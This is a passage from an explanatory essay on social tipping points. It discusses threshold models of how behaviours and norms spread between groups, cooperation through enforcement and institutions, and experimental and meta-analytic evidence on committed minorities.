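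In Centola's model, unlike many others, too much similarity between contacts doesn't trap a behaviour among the people who are already keen on it, because everyone can see what the first group has achieved, even people who know none of its members. A behaviour that people notice only among their own contacts wouldn't have this advantage.

Centola's example also makes contributing unusually attractive, because the average person values full success at 600 times the cost of taking part. With the running example's ratio of 2.5 to 1 and the other settings unchanged, no one would gain enough from their own contribution to cover its cost, however many others contributed. Every member would then have a reason to break an agreement to act together.

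## Does it matter which groups tip first, and when?

With two groups, East and West, the only question was whether the second would follow the first. With more groups, one may follow only after several of its neighbours have tipped, so the outcome can depend on which groups tip and how long they keep up the behaviour. Suppose again that people decide alone and can give up the behaviour when it is no longer worthwhile.

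### A ring of ten groups

In an illustrative example, ten large groups form a ring. Everyone has a threshold of 0.4 and so many contacts that chance doesn't affect the outcome. A share μ of each person's contacts are outside their own group, split equally between the two neighbouring groups.

Suppose first that μ is 0.5. If one group tips, half of each member's contacts are fellow members who have adopted, which is enough to sustain the behaviour without outside adopters. People in the group next door see 25% of their contacts adopt, which is too few for them to adopt too. But people in a group with a tipped neighbour on each side see 50% and follow. The second neighbour can tip long after the first, because the first will still have the behaviour.

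The choice of groups can therefore matter more than their number. If every second group tips, those five bring in the other five, but five tipped groups in a row bring in no others. Even eight tipped groups aren't enough if the remaining two are neighbours, because people in each of those two see only 25% adoption.

When μ is 0.7, timing matters as well. Members of a lone tipped group have only 30% of their contacts in it, so they start to give up the behaviour. If the groups on both sides of group B have just tipped, people in B see 70% adoption among their contacts and gain by adopting, while people in the two tipped groups see 30% and gain by stopping. All three groups keep the behaviour if B adopts before its neighbours give up, because the neighbours then see 65% adoption. Otherwise, people in B no longer see any adopters and have no reason to adopt.

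If everyone reconsiders equally often, adoption in group B peaks at 75% and then collapses, and all three groups lose the behaviour. But if people in B reconsider twice as often as their neighbours, adoption among those neighbours falls to about 63% and then recovers.

Switching costs can remove this time limit. With the earlier thresholds of 0.55 for adopting and 0.25 for giving up, a lone tipped group keeps the behaviour at μ = 0.7, so B can follow at any later time. But at μ = 0.5, the same switching cost keeps B from adopting, because the 50% adoption it sees now falls below the adoption threshold.

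Once μ is above 0.8, a single tipped neighbour supplies more than 40%, and the behaviour can travel round the ring one group at a time. It needs to start in two neighbouring groups, because in a lone group it usually fades before the neighbours follow.

### How one shift brings the next closer

Outside conditions are constant in the ring, but real groups often tip under slowly growing pressure. Brummitt, Barnett and D'Souza (2014), in *Coupled catastrophes*, model this for linked systems, such as countries where protests may break out. The state of the first system, x, is negative when few people protest and positive when many do. It changes according to

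dx/dt = −x³ + x + a,

where a is the outside pressure, such as rising unemployment. At moderate pressure, a low state and a high state are both stable. When a slowly rises past 0.385, the low state disappears and x jumps from about −0.58 to 1.15. Easing the pressure slightly doesn't reverse the jump, because x drops back only when a falls below −0.385.

A second system has its own outside pressure, b, and also responds to the first system with strength σ:

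dy/dt = −y³ + y + b + σx.

The second system tips when b + σx passes 0.385. If σ is 0.1, b would have to reach 0.443 just before the first system tips, but only 0.269 just after. If b is between those values, the first shift sets off the second immediately. Brummitt and colleagues call this range the synchronizing window, and it widens as σ increases.

If b is 0.26, the first system's shift isn't quite enough to tip the second. But x keeps rising with the pressure on the first system, and the second system tips when a reaches about 0.70.

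*What do we mean, 'tipping cascade'?* (Klose, Wunderling and colleagues, 2021) separates these cases in a similar model of ice sheets, ocean currents and ecosystems, with influence running both ways. In a domino cascade, the first shift is enough to cause the second. In a two-phase cascade, the second shift happens only if the pressure keeps rising, so holding the pressure steady after the first shift prevents it. In a joint cascade, the second system is already so close to its tipping point that the two shift together.

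The cases also differ in how much warning they give. A system close to its tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances. In a two-phase cascade, but not in a domino cascade, observers have time to look for this slowing in the second system after the first has tipped. Even then, Klose and colleagues found no clear level of the warning signs that distinguishes a system about to tip from one that will not.

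Shifts that happen close together may also have a common cause. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) describes how rising pressure can tip systems one after another even if they don't influence each other. Random shocks that hit several systems at once can turn a domino cascade into a joint one.

### Skipping over a group

Brummitt and colleagues then add a third system, which responds only to the second:

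dz/dt = −z³ + z + c + σy.

Suppose σ is 0.2 and b is 0.1. When the first system tips, y rises from about −1.01 to −0.75, and the second system stays in its low state. But this rise lowers the third system's tipping pressure from about 0.59 to 0.53, so the third system tips if c is 0.55.

No group can be skipped in the ring above, because each group adopts completely or not at all. Skipping becomes possible when members of a group have different thresholds. Suppose A, B and C are neighbours in the ring, μ is 0.5, and a fifth of B's members have a threshold of 0.2 while the rest have 0.4. When A tips, that fifth adopt, and the rest of B see 35% adoption and don't adopt. People in C now see 5% adoption. If the behaviour costs them so little that their threshold is 0.04, they adopt. B then has a tipped group on each side and becomes the last of the three to tip.

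Brummitt and colleagues looked for countries that protests skipped during the Arab Spring, which began in Tunisia in December 2010. They linked each country to the five others where its Facebook users had the most friends, and found ten apparent cases. For example, Saudi users had the most friends in Egypt, and Bahraini users had the most in Saudi Arabia. Protests began in Egypt in January 2011 and in Bahrain in February, but not in Saudi Arabia until March.

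The evidence for skipping is weak. The real protest dates produced more cases of skipping than 93% of randomly shuffled dates, just short of the usual 95% standard. The Facebook lists date from 2012 and include only the top five countries, so a direct link missing from the lists could explain some of the cases. Telephone records show such a link between Jordan and Oman, which accounts for two of the ten cases. Brummitt and colleagues also found signs of ordinary local spread. Of the 20 countries with protests, 11 bordered a country where protests had begun earlier, more than random dates would usually produce.

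### Shifts that are certain but slow

A group may be certain to follow its neighbour and still take a long time to tip. Ashwin, Creaser and Tsaneva-Atanasova (2017), in *Fast and slow domino regimes in transient network dynamics*, study systems that shift by chance and almost never shift back. When the links are weak, one shift only changes the odds of the next. At intermediate strength, the first shift makes the second inevitable after a delay, which can be very long if the links are barely strong enough to make it inevitable. When the links are strong, the systems shift almost together.

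They simulated three systems in a chain, with influence running in one direction. Without links, when the systems happened to shift in the order of the chain, the average waits for the first, second and third shifts were about 245, 335 and 673 units of time. With intermediate links, the second shift came about 4 units after the first, and the third about 5 units after that. With strong links, both gaps were 1 unit or less.

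An observer who sees one group tip and the next do nothing therefore can't conclude that the spread has stopped. In this model, the delay doesn't prevent further spread, because the first system stays in its new state. In the ring with μ at 0.7, the same delay would give the first groups time to revert.

### Fronts that move

When many groups lie side by side, successive shifts form a front between those that have the behaviour and those that don't. Barton and Turelli (2011), in *Spatial waves of advance with bistable dynamics*, analyse such fronts in populations spread evenly over a line or a map. One of their cases is *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that becomes more common among mosquitoes in a given place only once enough of them carry it. If p is the local share of carriers and q the local tipping point, p changes at a rate proportional to

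p(1 − p)(p − q).

The same formula describes adoption in a well-mixed group whose members copy people who are doing better, with the usual threshold as q.

Across the front, p takes every value from 0 to 1. Places gain adopters where p is above q and lose them where p is below q. The front advances if the gains outweigh the losses, which for this formula requires q to be below one half. Morris found the same limit for people who follow the threshold rule.

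The front's speed is proportional to ½ − q, where q is the threshold, so a behaviour with a threshold of 0.4 advances a third as fast as one with a threshold of 0.2. If q is above ½, the front retreats, however large the area where the behaviour began.

A front also needs a large enough starting patch, or dilution by the surrounding non-adopters will wipe it out. On a line, there is a profile of adoption at which local growth exactly offsets this dilution. A start that is above this profile everywhere spreads, and one below it everywhere dies out. Adoption at the centre of the profile is 67% when q is 0.4 and 31% when q is 0.2, both well above the local tipping point.

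On a map, the patch has to be larger because its edge curves outwards, so a person at the edge has more non-adopters than adopters nearby. Barton and Turelli estimate that a patch grows once its radius exceeds about 1/(1 − 2q), in units that reflect how far influence reaches and how fast adoption changes locally. This minimum radius is 1.7 units when q is 0.2, 5 when it is 0.4 and 50 when it is 0.49. For thresholds up to 0.35, they found that initial adoption of more than about 60% over a radius of five units is enough for the patch to grow.

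An advancing front can stop when it reaches an area where people live more densely, because those at the boundary have more contacts ahead of the front than behind it. A front with a threshold of 0.4 stops when density rises by 31%, whereas at a threshold of 0.1 the density has to rise about four and a half times. Nadin, Strugarek and Vauchelet (2017) proved that a steep enough rise in population can stop a front of this kind. Barton and Turelli therefore recommend starting in densely populated areas, from which the front can move into sparser ones.

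### Fronts that stall between groups

When the population consists of separate groups, a front can stall without any change in density. Suppose everyone in one group has adopted and their influence reaches the next group at rate m. Adoption in the second group, p, then changes at the rate

p(1 − p)(p − q) + m(1 − p).

Adoption in the second group stops rising where m equals p(q − p), which has a maximum of q²/4 at p = q/2. If m is smaller than q²/4, adoption settles below q/2. If m is larger, adoption keeps rising until everyone has adopted.

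In the running example, the minimum is 0.04, and a group just below it stays at almost 20% adoption. Halving the threshold to 0.2 cuts the influence needed to a quarter, or 0.01. The old behaviour can displace the new one in the same way, but it needs a rate of (1 − q)²/4, which is 0.09 in the running example. At rates between 0.04 and 0.09, only the new behaviour can take over a neighbouring group.

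These figures assume that the first group doesn't respond to the second, but Barton and Turelli found almost the same minimum for two groups that influence each other equally. In a long chain, only one of a group's two neighbours has adopted when the front reaches it, so the minimum total influence from both neighbours is about twice as high. If the links are weaker than that, the front gets stuck between two groups. According to *Bistable reaction-diffusion on a network* (2014), any arrangement of tipped and untipped groups on a finite network is stable if the links are weak enough.

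Kouvaris, Kori and Mikhailov (2012) show in *Traveling and pinned fronts in bistable reaction-diffusion systems on networks* that a group with many neighbours can also stop a front. In their model, activity flows between linked sites, each with a low and a high state. In a branching tree, a site just ahead of an outward-moving front receives activity from one active neighbour and loses it to all the others. When the local tipping point was a fifth of the way from the low state to the high one and links had a strength of 0.1, the front passed through sites with up to four links, stopped at sites with five or six, and retreated at sites with twelve.

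A front moves more easily towards the trunk than away from it, because several active branches feed each site ahead of it. When Kouvaris and colleagues reduced the link strength to 0.03, fronts still moved towards the trunk but no longer away from it. Whether a behaviour spreads can therefore depend on where it starts, even when the links and local tipping points are the same.

The same was true on a random network of 500 sites, where a front that began at a site with few links reached the whole network, while one that began at a hub failed to spread under the same settings. A hub loses activity to many neighbours at once and may fall back before any of them tips. This finding goes against the advice to recruit the best-connected people, which came from models in which adoption is permanent. The result also depends on a site being able to lose more activity with each extra link. If a group's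 members have a fixed number of outside contacts, the group wouldn't lose more by having more neighbouring groups, but it would have fewer contacts in each of them.

### When people move between groups

The behaviour can also spread to the next group when adopters move there. In the ring with μ at 0.5, suppose only group A has tipped, and 35% of its members swap places with 35% of the neighbouring group B. People in A then see 41% adoption, so the newcomers there adopt. This raises the adoption that people in B see from 34% to about 43%, and the rest of B adopts too. The movers have to keep the behaviour until the newcomers in A have adopted, even though they see only 34% adoption at first.

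If only 20% of each group swap, people in B never see more than 35% adoption, and the behaviour stays in A. If half swap, people in both groups see less than 38%, and the behaviour dies out in both. In this example, the behaviour spreads to both groups only if between 30% and 40% of each group swap, which fits Granovetter's suspicion that a little movement can achieve more than a lot.

In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated a committed minority who moved around a network and never gave up the new behaviour. In each step, a committed person might swap places with a randomly chosen neighbour. Everyone else adopted the behaviour they had seen most often around them in that step and the previous few, and kept their current behaviour if there was a tie. The networks were grids and rings with some random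 links.

In one set of simulations with 100 people and 200 steps, the share of committed people needed for half the population to adopt the behaviour was between 28% and 40% when nobody moved. When committed people moved in 10% or 25% of steps, it was between 8% and 19%. On a given network, movement reduced the share by about 43% to 78%. Small amounts of movement produced most of the reduction, and further movement made little difference. With movement, the committed minority generally had to be larger on networks where people had more contacts.

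Shymanski and colleagues found that the share needed kept falling as the simulation ran for more steps, and that with enough time even a small moving minority usually won everyone over. The figures therefore partly reflect how quickly a minority wins, and don't show that one below 8% must fail. Longer memories raised the share needed, though each extra step of memory raised it by less than the one before.

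A small minority can eventually win, probably because converts who are clustered together can help each other keep the new behaviour, like the square of four on Newton and Angus's grid. Committed people who pass by can then enlarge the square. Converts outside such clusters sometimes returned to the old behaviour when the committed people moved on, so adoption often fell before it rose again.

The simulations leave out the risk that appeared in the ring when half of each group swapped. The committed people keep the behaviour wherever they go, however much worse off it would make them. Nobody else chooses to move, so people with the old behaviour don't reinforce it in new neighbourhoods. Shymanski and colleagues note that letting everyone move could change the numbers. The results are therefore a better guide to what travelling organisers could achieve than to the effects of ordinary migration.

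## Can cooperation spread when it never pays the individual?

Every cascade so far has needed a point at which adopting becomes the better choice. Schelling's free-rider case has no such point, because people who abstain get the benefit without the continuing burden of taking part. Adding early adopters or ties between groups will not make adopting the better choice. For the behaviour to spread, the payoffs or the way people choose must change.

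### Enforcement supplies a threshold

Suppose adopters make life harder for abstainers, for example by scolding them or refusing to trade with them. An abstainer loses fx, where x is the share of adopters among the people they meet. Adopting is then better for the individual when fx exceeds the running cost c, so the threshold is c/f. With a penalty f of 1 and a running cost of 0.4, the threshold is 0.4 again. A penalty of 0.5 raises it to 0.8, and a penalty below 0.4 is too small to create a threshold. The benefit B no longer matters, because everyone in the group receives it whether or not they adopt.

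Punishing people takes effort too, so members may adopt the behaviour but leave the punishing to others. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation* that a slight tendency to copy the majority can be enough to prevent this. Once nearly everyone cooperates, punishers have little to punish, so they are barely worse off than anyone else.

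A stronger tendency to copy the majority can create a threshold without punishment. Suppose the pull of the majority, measured on the same scale as payoffs, rises evenly from −0.8 when nobody has adopted the behaviour to 0.8 when everyone has. It then outweighs a cost of 0.4 once more than 75% have adopted. Such a threshold is always above one half, because copying the majority favours the behaviour only when most people have already adopted it.

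### Copying successful neighbours

Enforcement can maintain a norm within one group, but it gives a neighbouring group no reason to adopt it. Boyd and Richerson (2002), in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, proposed that the norm can spread between groups if people copy whoever is doing well, including people in neighbouring groups. Collins (2012), in *Boyd and Richerson’s group selection*, describes their example of a norm about drinking. Drinking harms people in the long run, but some drink anyway because they care mostly about the present. Where puritans are common, their disapproval discourages drinking and the group is better off. Puritans and tolerant people also irritate each other, so each norm is more comfortable to hold where it is common.

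In the version that Boyd and colleagues simulated, a share x of a group follows the norm, and the payoffs are

1 + s(x − q) + gx for followers and
1 + gx for everyone else.

Here g is the benefit to the whole group, s is the strength of the pressure to conform and q is the local tipping point. Each person then observes one other person, who belongs to another group with probability m, and copies that person with probability

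½[1 + β(the other's payoff − own payoff)],

where β is the strength of the preference for successful people. Inside a group, g cancels out because everyone gets it. Between groups it matters, because people from a better-off group look more successful.

In the running example with a penalty of 1, a follower gets x − 0.4 and everyone else gets nothing. Suppose β is 1, everyone in East follows the norm and nobody in West does. A person in West who observes someone in East sees a payoff of 0.6 and copies it with probability 0.8. The convert is then worse off, because followers are still rare in West, and tends to switch back after observing other people there. Adoption in West changes at the rate

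(1 − x)[(1 − m)x(x − 0.4) + 0.8m].

The expression in brackets is smallest when x is 0.2. If m is above about 5%, the expression is positive even there, and the norm takes over West. People who worked out their own gain would need to see 40% adoption. The old norm could take over East only if m were above about 21%, because people in East seldom copy poorer neighbours.

A worked example in the Cultural Evolution Society's *Coordination and norms* gives a similar result. A norm with a threshold of one-third starts at 60% in one group and 10% in another. When 1% of observations are of the other group, the norm takes over the first group but not the second. At 2%, it fluctuates in the second group for a while and then takes over there too.

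The mechanism relies on people copying a behaviour that benefits individuals elsewhere but not yet at home. They must also see how well outsiders are doing and correctly identify why. People do copy success from a different setting, but they can easily copy the wrong part of it. The Cultural Evolution Society describes how members of Pacific cargo cults built wooden control towers after the Second World War, hoping to become as wealthy as the American soldiers they had watched.

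### Why it helps to have few neighbours

A norm must survive in its first group before it can spread, so copying within the group has to be strong compared with mixing between groups. But strong copying also helps neighbouring groups keep their old norm, so outside influence has to be concentrated to change it.

In a ring of ten groups with the same payoffs as before, where people observe outsiders only in the two neighbouring groups, a norm that starts in one group spreads round the ring if more than about 12% of observations are of outsiders. If people instead observe all nine other groups equally, only a ninth of their outside observations are of the successful group. For the norm to spread, outside observations would have to exceed 40% of the total, but above about 21% the first group loses the norm. Boyd and colleagues report the same result in general. With strong copying and mixing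 among all groups, the norm stays common where it began but does not spread. When people observe only a few neighbouring groups, each group that tips can tip the next, much like the moving fronts in the previous section.

Cooperation can also spread through competition between groups. Boyd and colleagues simulated 50 groups of 1,000 people, with the norm established in one. Each year, a group with no followers had a 1.5% chance of dying out, while a group in which everyone followed the norm had no chance of dying out. People from a single surviving group resettled each empty place. The norm spread over about 500 simulated years, although people observed all the groups equally and the norm did not directly raise the group's overall payoff. Boyd and colleagues chose an extinction rate roughly in line with estimates for tribal societies.

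Neither route explains how the first group acquires the norm. A small group can acquire it by chance. In a larger group, the norm may spread along with something else that people want to copy. Boyd and colleagues imagine a lakeside village where low-status fishermen work as a cooperative. When the weather changes and fish become the main source of protein, other villagers start to imitate the fishermen, and may pick up their cooperative habits as well as their fishing skills.

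### The objection about slow cultural change

In four papers published in 2007 and 2008, Lehmann, Feldman and colleagues disputed the claim that culture makes large-scale cooperation easier to evolve. In some of their models, cooperation could spread under a narrower range of conditions when people learned behaviour from unrelated people than when they inherited it from their parents. They also found that copying the majority made it harder for a rare cooperative behaviour to spread.

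Boyd and colleagues replied that these results depend on slow cultural change or thorough mixing. If people only slightly prefer to copy the successful, contact between groups evens out most of their differences before any norm can become established. In a simulation of 500 groups of 100 people, in which 2% of people's observations were of outsiders, about 20% of the variation in behaviour lay between groups when this preference was weak. About 80% did when it was strong, because most groups had nearly settled on one norm or the other.

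Cooperation can still spread when copying is weak, because members of a small group often acquired their behaviour from the same person. The people who benefit from a cooperator are therefore more likely than average to be cooperators themselves. In Boyd and colleagues' simulation with groups of 100, this effect caused a beneficial norm to increase over thousands of periods. The effect fades as groups grow, since two members are then less likely to have learned from the same source, whereas strong copying keeps groups different whatever their size.

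Researchers also disagreed about how punishment could evolve. Lehmann and colleagues had suggested that it could do so only if people acquired it together with cooperation. Boyd and colleagues altered an earlier simulation so that people copied the two traits from different individuals. Punishment still evolved when copying was strong compared with movement between groups, but not when copying was relatively weak.

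The two sides' models are therefore compatible, and the dispute comes down to how fast real cultures change. Boyd and colleagues point out that new practices often spread to everyone in less than a generation, and that peoples living a few kilometres apart can have very different languages and moral systems. This is good evidence that groups can stay different despite contact. It is weaker evidence that norms spread because neighbours copy success, since the pressure that preserves a group's customs also keeps better ones out. (The next section takes up contribution games in villages, which bear on this more directly.)

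Collins asks whether "group selection" is the right name for this process, since the norm spreads within each new group partly because it benefits individuals there. This is a fair point. Once enough people enforce a norm, individuals are better off following it. Boyd and Richerson therefore show how a society can move from one self-sustaining norm to a better one, but not how cooperation could spread if it continued to leave individuals worse off.

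### Institutions that a group pays for

Groups often leave enforcement to an institution, such as a warden or a public health office, which they must pay for. Hébert-Dufresne, Waring and colleagues (2021), in *Source-sink cooperation dynamics constrain institutional evolution in a group-structured society*, modelled how such institutions spread together with the behaviour they support.

Each group has 20 members and an institution with a strength from 0 to 5. Adopters pass the behaviour on at a rate proportional to the institution's strength, and drop it at a constant rate. With no institution, the behaviour dies out. Each adopter brings the group a benefit of 0.18, and each level of strength takes away c. From time to time a group moves up or down one level, and it is more likely to do so if groups at the new level are doing better. These gains and losses directly affect only how groups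 change level, and individuals don't weigh them when they adopt or drop the behaviour.

Institutions and cooperation flourished together when the cost c was slightly below about 1.9, and both collapsed when it was slightly above. A rough calculation suggests why the change is so abrupt. At c = 1.9, a first level of enforcement gives a group of 20 a net benefit only if it adds about eleven adopters. An institution that supports only a few adopters leaves the group worse off than having none, so groups abandon it and those adopters disappear too. The rate at which adopters pass on the behaviour has a similar critical value. Near these critical values, cooperation sometimes spread for a while before collapsing, and the outcome could depend on how many groups had institutions at the start.

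Groups can also face a barrier to building an institution. In one case, about 20% of groups had no institution and about 25% had one of strength 3, but very few had strength 1 or 2. A weak institution burdens the group without keeping the behaviour going, so groups with none would have to do worse before they could do better.

More contact between groups reduced both cooperation and the number of institutions. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues attribute this to leakage, in which people in groups without institutions pick up the behaviour from other groups. It doesn't last there, but it makes those groups look successful, so other groups have less reason to pay for an institution. In the running example, full adoption is worth 0.6 per person, or 0.4 after paying 0.2 for a warden. A group without a warden does better than that if imitation alone keeps adoption above two-thirds. Even a smaller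 leak reduces what the group would gain by hiring one.

However, the equations multiply every route to adoption by the strength of the institution, so a group at level 0 can't gain adopters, even from outside. Its adopters must be left over from a time when it had an institution. A single parameter controls both the spread of behaviour between groups and the rate at which groups change institutions. When it rises, more of the groups at level 0 have only recently given up enforcement and still benefit from it. Some of the apparent free-riding is therefore groups benefiting from their own past enforcement, and the simulations can't separate this from leakage.

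Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues suggest that something similar happens when US states with strict public health rules protect their neighbours, or when non-union workers benefit from the pay a union negotiates. They recommend pilot projects that let other groups copy the behaviour and the institution together. Encouraging people everywhere to adopt the behaviour could be partly self-defeating, because it hides the difference the institution makes. They also recommend helping governments learn from one another's policies, although in their model faster learning always comes with more leakage.

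### How fast groups should copy policies

St-Onge, Burgio and colleagues (2023), in *Paradoxes in the co-evolution of contagions and institutions*, used a separate rate for the copying of policies. They modelled harmful contagions, such as diseases or misinformation, so here a stronger institution slows the spread. Groups lose something for each level of institutional strength and for each infected member.

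When the contagion was highly infectious, slow copying greatly reduced the number of infected people, but the number stayed high when copying was a hundred times faster. Groups that copied slowly kept a strict policy long enough for infections to fall, so others could see that it worked. With fast copying, groups that had only just adopted the policy still had many infections, which made it look burdensome and ineffective.

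However, only fast copying eradicated a mild contagion that, without any policy, would have infected just under 10% of people. Slow copying left many groups without a policy for long periods, during which infections could build up again.

When copying was slow, a more infectious contagion could infect fewer people, because it led groups to choose stronger policies. Groups with the weakest policy always had fewer infections than they would have had if every group had chosen that policy, while groups with the strongest policy always had more than if every group had chosen theirs.

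These findings don't apply directly to cooperation. A policy that suppresses a disease removes the reason to keep the policy, so the population in this model settles into the same state wherever it starts. An institution that spreads cooperation becomes more worthwhile as the number of adopters grows, which is why Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues found sudden collapses and more than one possible outcome. But delay matters in both cases. If an institution takes two years to change behaviour and other groups judge it after six months, they will see its cost and little of its benefit.

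### When one more contributor makes the difference

Cooperation may also have a threshold without enforcement, if people interact in groups where one more contribution is sometimes decisive. Civilini and colleagues (2024) found such a threshold in a population playing a mix of two-player and three-player games. *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas* (Villegas and Meloni, 2026) restates the model and analyses it further.

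In a two-player game, each person gets 1 if both contribute and nothing if neither does. If only one contributes, that person loses 0.1 and the other gets 1.1. Holding back is therefore better by 0.1 whatever the other player does. The same is true in a three-player game if both of the others contribute or neither does. But if exactly one of them contributes, contributing is better by 0.5. When a share x of a well-mixed population contributes and a share δ of the games have three players, the average gain from contributing is

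−0.1 + 1.2δx(1 − x).

The product x(1 − x) is never more than one quarter, so this gain can be positive only if more than a third of the games have three players. Above that level, contributions grow once a critical mass of people contribute. If 40% of games have three players, the critical mass is 30% of people, and the share who contribute settles at about 70%. If half do, the critical mass is 21% and the final share is 79%. If all do, the figures are 9% and 91%.

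As in the dinner-party game, the threshold arises because one player's contribution can decide the outcome. If the cost were 0.4 instead of 0.1, even a population playing only three-player games would have a critical mass only if contributing were better by more than 0.4 in the decisive case. Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues (2025), in *Drivers of cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*, call a game with such a decisive case a "relaxed" dilemma. In a "strong" dilemma, holding back is better in every case, and no mixture of such games gives a well-mixed population a critical mass.

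Sadekar and colleagues also let people behave differently in games of different sizes. In their simulations, 1,500 people each belonged to four pairs and two groups of three, and half of them contributed at the start. When people copied behaviour only between games of the same size, they stopped contributing in pairs but could all go on contributing in groups of three if the decisive contribution was valuable enough.

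A little copying between pairs and groups of three usually reduced cooperation, but a lot of it increased cooperation, especially if the pairs were nested inside the groups of three. In one set of simulations, contributing in the decisive case was better than not contributing by only 0.1. When 30% of copying was between sizes, nesting made no difference. At 90%, everyone contributed as long as more than nine-tenths of the pairs also shared a group of three. The success of people who contributed in groups of three probably encouraged contributing in pairs, where it didn't benefit the individual. When the same people meet in both settings, contributors also mostly benefit one another.

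Some cooperation survived even in strong dilemmas, usually among 10% to 20% of people, and more where nesting was high. This is the closest these studies come to cooperation that never benefits the individual. But whenever everyone made the same choice in games of one size, Sadekar and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier, mixed state. The figures therefore show how much cooperation there was while it lasted, but not that it would last indefinitely.

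### Does the threshold need groups?

Villegas and Meloni show that a model can have a critical mass of contributors without group interaction. In their version, all interactions are pairwise, but encounters leave short-lived memories. The memory of two contributors meeting can lead someone else to contribute, while the memory of a contributor meeting a non-contributor discourages contributing. A person who remembers one encounter during the next is in effect responding to two people, as in a three-player game.

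Villegas and Meloni set the rates in this version to match the average payoffs in the game. The two versions then had the same critical mass and the same sudden jump in contributions. So an observer who sees cooperation rise suddenly at a certain level can't tell from that alone whether people were responding to whole groups or to a series of individual encounters. This doesn't mean that real groups are unimportant, since the rates were deliberately matched to the payoffs.

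They argue more broadly that three-player games move the thresholds without changing the large-scale behaviour, the way cooperation spreads or dies out near a critical point. To test this, they simulated a single contributor among non-contributors on a triangular grid, once with only two-player games and once with only three-player games. In both cases, the chance that any contributors were left fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of time. But the critical payoff, the least a lone contributor among non-contributors had to gain for contributions to persist, was 0.04 in the two-player games and 0.26 in the three-player games.

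Both of those payoffs are positive, so on the grid contributing benefited someone whose neighbours all held back. The test therefore does not cover the case where cooperation never benefits the individual. Villegas and Meloni also tested the sudden jump only in well-mixed populations and on random networks of groups, not on the grid. A difference in thresholds may matter more to a campaign than a shared large-scale pattern, because the threshold determines how many contributors the campaign has to find.

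### A shared risk

A danger that a group can avert only together has a similar effect. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games*, consider groups of N people who each start with an amount b and can pay c towards a common target. If at least M of them pay, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, they lose everything with probability r. Paying makes a difference only if exactly M − 1 of the others pay, so it is worthwhile when

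C(N − 1, M − 1) x^(M−1) (1 − x)^(N−M) × rb > c,

where C(N − 1, M − 1) is the number of ways to choose M − 1 people from the other N − 1.

A collective target can turn free-riding into partial coordination, in which some people keep paying but others don't. Suppose everyone starts with 2, a group of eight needs five people to pay 0.4 each, and failure is certain to cost everyone all they have. Paying is then worthwhile when between about 41% and 73% of the population pays. If the share starts below 41%, people stop paying; if it starts above, it settles at 73%, and about 85% of groups reach the target. If the risk of loss after failure is below about 68%, paying is never worthwhile, however many others pay.

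Wang and colleagues then let risk and cost respond to behaviour, so that both fall when many people cooperate and rise when few do. The population can end in two or three states, depending on the initial risk, cost and share of cooperators. The state in which nobody cooperates, and both risk and cost are at their highest, is always stable, because one cooperator can't reach the target alone. Greater risk therefore doesn't guarantee that people will start to cooperate, even when it would make cooperation worthwhile once enough of them had started.

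## What do experiments and field data show?

Experiments show that a committed minority can overturn a convention in a single group where any member may meet any other. There is much less evidence that change in one group triggers change in another. Researchers have run the same game in many separate groups and mapped a convention across a large network of scientists, but neither kind of study observed a costly behaviour spreading from one group to another.

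### A committed quarter

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) formed ten online groups of about 20 people and paid them to agree on a name for a person in a picture. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers' confederates joined and kept using a different one. Any two people in a group could meet, so there were no subgroups. The groups differed only in their share of confederates.

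In five of ten groups, confederates promoting a new name made up less than a quarter of the people, and hardly anyone else adopted it. In the other five they made up a quarter or more, and uptake of the new name reached 72%, according to *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024). In Sierra Club's *How Many People Do You Need to Change the Culture?*, Centola reports no difference between committed minorities of 10% and 21%. The tipping point therefore seems to lie between 21% and 25%, though ten groups are too few to locate it exactly.

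The two names were equally good, so based on payoffs alone, people should switch only when half of their partners use the new one. A committed quarter can be enough because people judge by the partners they happen to have met. Suppose everyone remembers their last five partners and uses the name that most of them used. If a quarter of a large group is committed to the new name, there is a 10% chance that at least three of someone's five partners used it. The people who switch make the new name more common, which leads others to switch, until everyone uses it. With 15% committed, the chance is below 3%, and the new name stalls at about 6% of the uncommitted people.

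Under this rule, the critical share is about 17%. It rises when people remember more interactions, because they then have a more accurate picture of the group. In the simulations in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, it is about 31% when people remember 25 interactions, and small populations can tip at a lower share than large ones. The model that Centola and colleagues tested gives about 25% only when its population size and number of rounds match the experiment's, so that figure is specific to that game. In the model of Iacopini and colleagues, a far smaller minority can win if people are slow to settle on a name.

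Participants in the experiment also paid nothing to adopt or use the new name, so they risked only failing to match a partner. If switching had cost a quarter of the value of a match in each round, someone who remembers five partners would need four of them, rather than three, to have used the new name before switching. With a quarter of the group committed, the chance of meeting that threshold falls from 10% to 1.6%, and the group no longer tips.

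The confederates also had nothing to lose, whereas early adopters of a costly behaviour bear a loss until enough others join. The experiment therefore shows what a committed minority can do once it exists, but it did not test how hard it is to recruit one.

### Averages across many studies

Other estimates of the critical share vary widely. In *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025) looked for a pattern in these estimates. They searched for studies from 2001 to September 2023 on behaviours that spread through reinforcement by several people. They found 33 studies this way and another 27 through reference lists and earlier reviews, then excluded 21 that dealt only with spread from a single contact, leaving 39.

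Everall and colleagues found an average tipping point of 24% in models and 27% in empirical results, with tipping possible at shares between 10% and 43%. These similar averages are limited support for a general rule of about a quarter, because the researchers counted a case only if the new behaviour began with a minority and ended with a majority. This excluded any starting share of 50% or more, so a behaviour like avoiding flights, for which Berger and colleagues imagined a tipping point of 90%, could not appear in the data. Even if critical shares were spread evenly between 0 and 50%, their average would be 25%.

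The rule also excludes minorities that failed, so the averages don't measure how likely a committed quarter of a group is to succeed. Everall and colleagues stress that tipping is not guaranteed and offer the range from 10% to 43% as a guide to where it is possible.

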